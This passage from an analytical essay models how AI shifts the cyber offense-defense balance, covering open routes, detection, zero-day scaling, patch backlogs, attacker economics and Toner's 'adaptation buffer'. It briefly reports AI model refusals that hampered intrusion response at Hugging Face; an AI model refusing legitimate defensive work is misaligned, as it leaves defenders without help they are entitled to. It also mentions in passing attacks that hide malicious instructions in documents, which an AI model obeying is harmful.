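The second row accounts for the likelihood that a company that patches one server late probably patches the others late too. Without the restriction, careful defenders leave 1% of routes open and careless ones leave 9%, which still averages 5%. The restriction doubles both figures. The average risk falls because attackers get into the careless companies early and the careful ones last much longer. This raises the break point for defenders as a group, but not for the careless half.

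Dependence does harm when one safeguard is supposed to back up another, as with the several approvals at Bybit.

I'd take the row with a half-open route most seriously. If a help desk believes half the people who call it, the attacker has an even chance before trying anything technical, and the restriction adds only 12 points of risk instead of 25. A cartel's bribes and threats can have the same effect. Weak human routes lower the break point a lot and make the limits on the defender's AI matter less, so a defender with such a route should deal with it before worrying about refusals.

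Attackers also don't use every open route. Historically, they exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, according to Just Security, an American law and policy site. An organization's list of unpatched flaws therefore overstates *k*, perhaps by a lot, and understates its break point. But the figure predates Claude Mythos's ability to write exploits quickly. If attackers get models like that, they will use a larger share of the flaws, and the break point will fall even if defenders do as well as before.

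### Catching the intruder and recovering

In the last row of the table, a restricted defender that catches half of all break-ins in time is exactly as safe as an unrestricted one that catches none. The restricted defender has twice as many open routes, but detection halves the number of break-ins that succeed. This is encouraging because ordinary commercial models help with much of the work of detection.

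This calculation assumes that the restriction does not affect detection. At Hugging Face, the refusals came during the response to an intrusion. If refusals reduced the share of break-ins caught in time from half to a quarter, the restricted defender's risk over ten routes would rise from 40% to 54%.

Recovery is another layer of defense. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) separates spending on finding weaknesses before an attack from spending on repairs after one. The paper studies attacks on AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in documents, but the distinction applies more widely. In the paper's numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making it less likely. Faster repair therefore helps when an attacker locks files, but not when an attacker steals model weights.

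### Whether the flaws run out

The breach model treats *p* as fixed, though both sides are now spending heavily on AI that finds flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that as both sides invest more, the growth first helps attackers and later helps defenders. They call this "offensive-then-defensive" scaling.

Their model of zero-days assumes a system with *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. A flaw that both have found is no longer a zero-day, so the attacker can expect to be left with *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*. With 100 flaws and equal effort, this number rises to 25 when each side finds 50 flaws, then falls to zero when each finds all 100. The last column below, which isn't in their article, applies the formula to a defender whose restricted AI finds 20% fewer flaws.

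| Flaws the attacker finds, out of 100 | Zero-days left against an equal defender | Zero-days left against a restricted defender |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

At first, the two sides search a large pool and rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker keeps nearly everything it finds. Later, the defender has found almost all the flaws, and few are left that only the attacker knows about. The restriction hardly matters early on but matters a great deal near the end, when it keeps the defender from finding the remaining flaws. Because one zero-day may be all an attacker needs, going from 25 to nine is less of an improvement than it sounds, and most of the benefit comes from finding the last few flaws.

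This is a reason to worry more about restricting defenders as AI improves. The argument assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe state these assumptions openly. They tested variations and expect the basic pattern to hold under reasonable changes. The defender benefits if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. This could easily be true today, because attackers and defenders often use similar models or even the same one.

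Their pattern also holds only if a defender that spends enough can cover everything. They doubt that a warship can do this against missiles, because each interceptor may miss and only so many can fly at once. If both sides fire more missiles, more of the attacker's get through. They leave the study of attacks that trick people to future work, but I'd guess these attacks resemble missiles more than software, because employees can't be patched and a company always has new ones.

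Even in software, a flaw may stay unfixed after it is found, as the backlog after Project Glasswing shows. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) treats repairs as a queue. If usable reports arrive faster than a team can deal with them, the backlog grows, and the team also gets worse at picking out the urgent ones. New code keeps adding flaws, so the backlog may remain even after the old flaws run out.

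Faghani simulated a network of 260 linked systems in which AI made discovery eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.66. Weakening the links between systems by 60%, as segmentation does, left 0.83, and doing both left 0.62. Faghani writes in the abstract that segmentation can beat faster repair in networks built around a few hubs, but in this simulation, which used that kind of network, faster repair gave the lower risk score. The parameters were assumed, not measured, so either ranking is weak evidence for what would work best at a real company.

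*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that a flaw draws more attackers the longer it stays open. In its model, the expected number of attacks stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. For example, if the number of attackers on each open flaw doubles every month and defenders close two-thirds of the remaining flaws each month, the total number of attackers shrinks by a third every month. If defenders close only one-third, the total grows by a third every month without limit, and a few flaws left unpatched eventually account for nearly all the attacks.

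In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the number of open flaws stays the same when AI makes attackers and defenders each four times faster, roughly as one would expect from Christiano's assumption. But because everything in the model happens four times as fast, the same number of open flaws should produce four times as many successful attacks per month. When attackers have the advantage in AI, successful exploits rise disproportionately.

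Flat ransomware payments don't show that defenders are keeping up with attackers, since payments also depend on how many victims refuse to pay. Some people think this kind of modeling overstates the danger because the balance between attack and defense has rarely changed. Maxwell Tabarrok argued this partly from long-run figures on deaths in war, which show no clear trend. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance either.

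### When the attacker can go elsewhere

A ransomware group can give up on a company, and it will probably try another route in only while the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $60,000 to the group. Each new route then has an expected value of $3,000 (5% of $60,000) against the unrestricted defender and $6,000 (10%) against the restricted one. If a route costs $4,000 to try, the group leaves the company with the unrestricted defender alone and keeps attacking the other.

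So a small difference in *p* can have a very large effect when the attacker has a choice. Majumdar and Chavan model a similar decision, in which the defender invests first and the attacker then chooses how hard to search. They calculate the cheapest combination of discovery and repair that would deter the attacker from searching.

For a company that is a bit safer than its competitors, this raises the break point well above what the breach model suggests. It can't help every company at once, because one of them is always the easiest target. The advantage may also be temporary. If AI cuts the cost of trying a route from $4,000 to $400, both companies in the example are worth attacking, and the gang can attack both.

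Being harder to break into than other targets does not protect a defender whom the attacker specifically wants. If an NSO customer has named a journalist as the target, a stranger's less secure phone is no substitute, and paying for another exploit chain may still be worthwhile.

### Using the delay before abilities spread

All of these calculations change with time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious groups by controlling chips, weights and safeguards. She thinks this can't work for long. The first model with a given ability may be very expensive to train, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. A government that wants to keep a fixed level of hacking ability from spreading therefore has to watch more and more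 people with smaller and smaller computers.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year, until the authorities have to monitor anyone with enough soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that controls on real nuclear weapons have been enforceable, up to a point, because the weapons need enriched uranium, while AI has no bottleneck quite like it.

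Toner proposes instead to treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The idea builds on *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which argued for reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread. Toner would lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

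Many of the measures Toner suggests taking in the time available, such as teaching power grid operators what to expect and planning how to recover from a large attack, need no special AI. In the breach model, these measures raise *p* or help the defender limit the damage, even for organizations that will never qualify for trusted access.

Estimates of the time available are short. IAPS puts Chinese models seven months behind American ones. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that, by most assessments, China will match the new American hacking abilities in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. Both estimates are close to the measured lag for open-weight models after Project Glasswing.

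IAPS also cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities now double every four months, compared with every eight months before. With a seven-month lag, the best model would be about 3.4 times as capable as its follower at the new rate and 1.8 times at the old one. Faster progress gives defenders with access a bigger lead in ability, but it doesn't give a hospital more time to install patches.

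A commenter on Toner's post wrote that "automation isn't automatic". A defender with a better model still has to connect it to its systems, check its work and train people to use it. Toner concedes that the plan could fail if AI advances too quickly, if someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if infrastructure proves too hard to overhaul.

Others disagree about how to use the buffer. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) calls current access restrictions excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. An article in Lawfare recommends that the US government hire more technical staff and prepare to evaluate open-source models before the next surprise. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the need for defense is the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. He adds, in remarks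 that Willison (2026) quotes, that this mustn't become "an excuse for recklessness".

I find Toner's argument persuasive, but Toner was mainly worried about terrorists and other people with little skill of their own. The buffer against them lasts until they can download a model that does nearly everything for them. Skilled groups like NSO need much less help, so a ministry that expects to face them should plan for a shorter buffer than the published estimates suggest.
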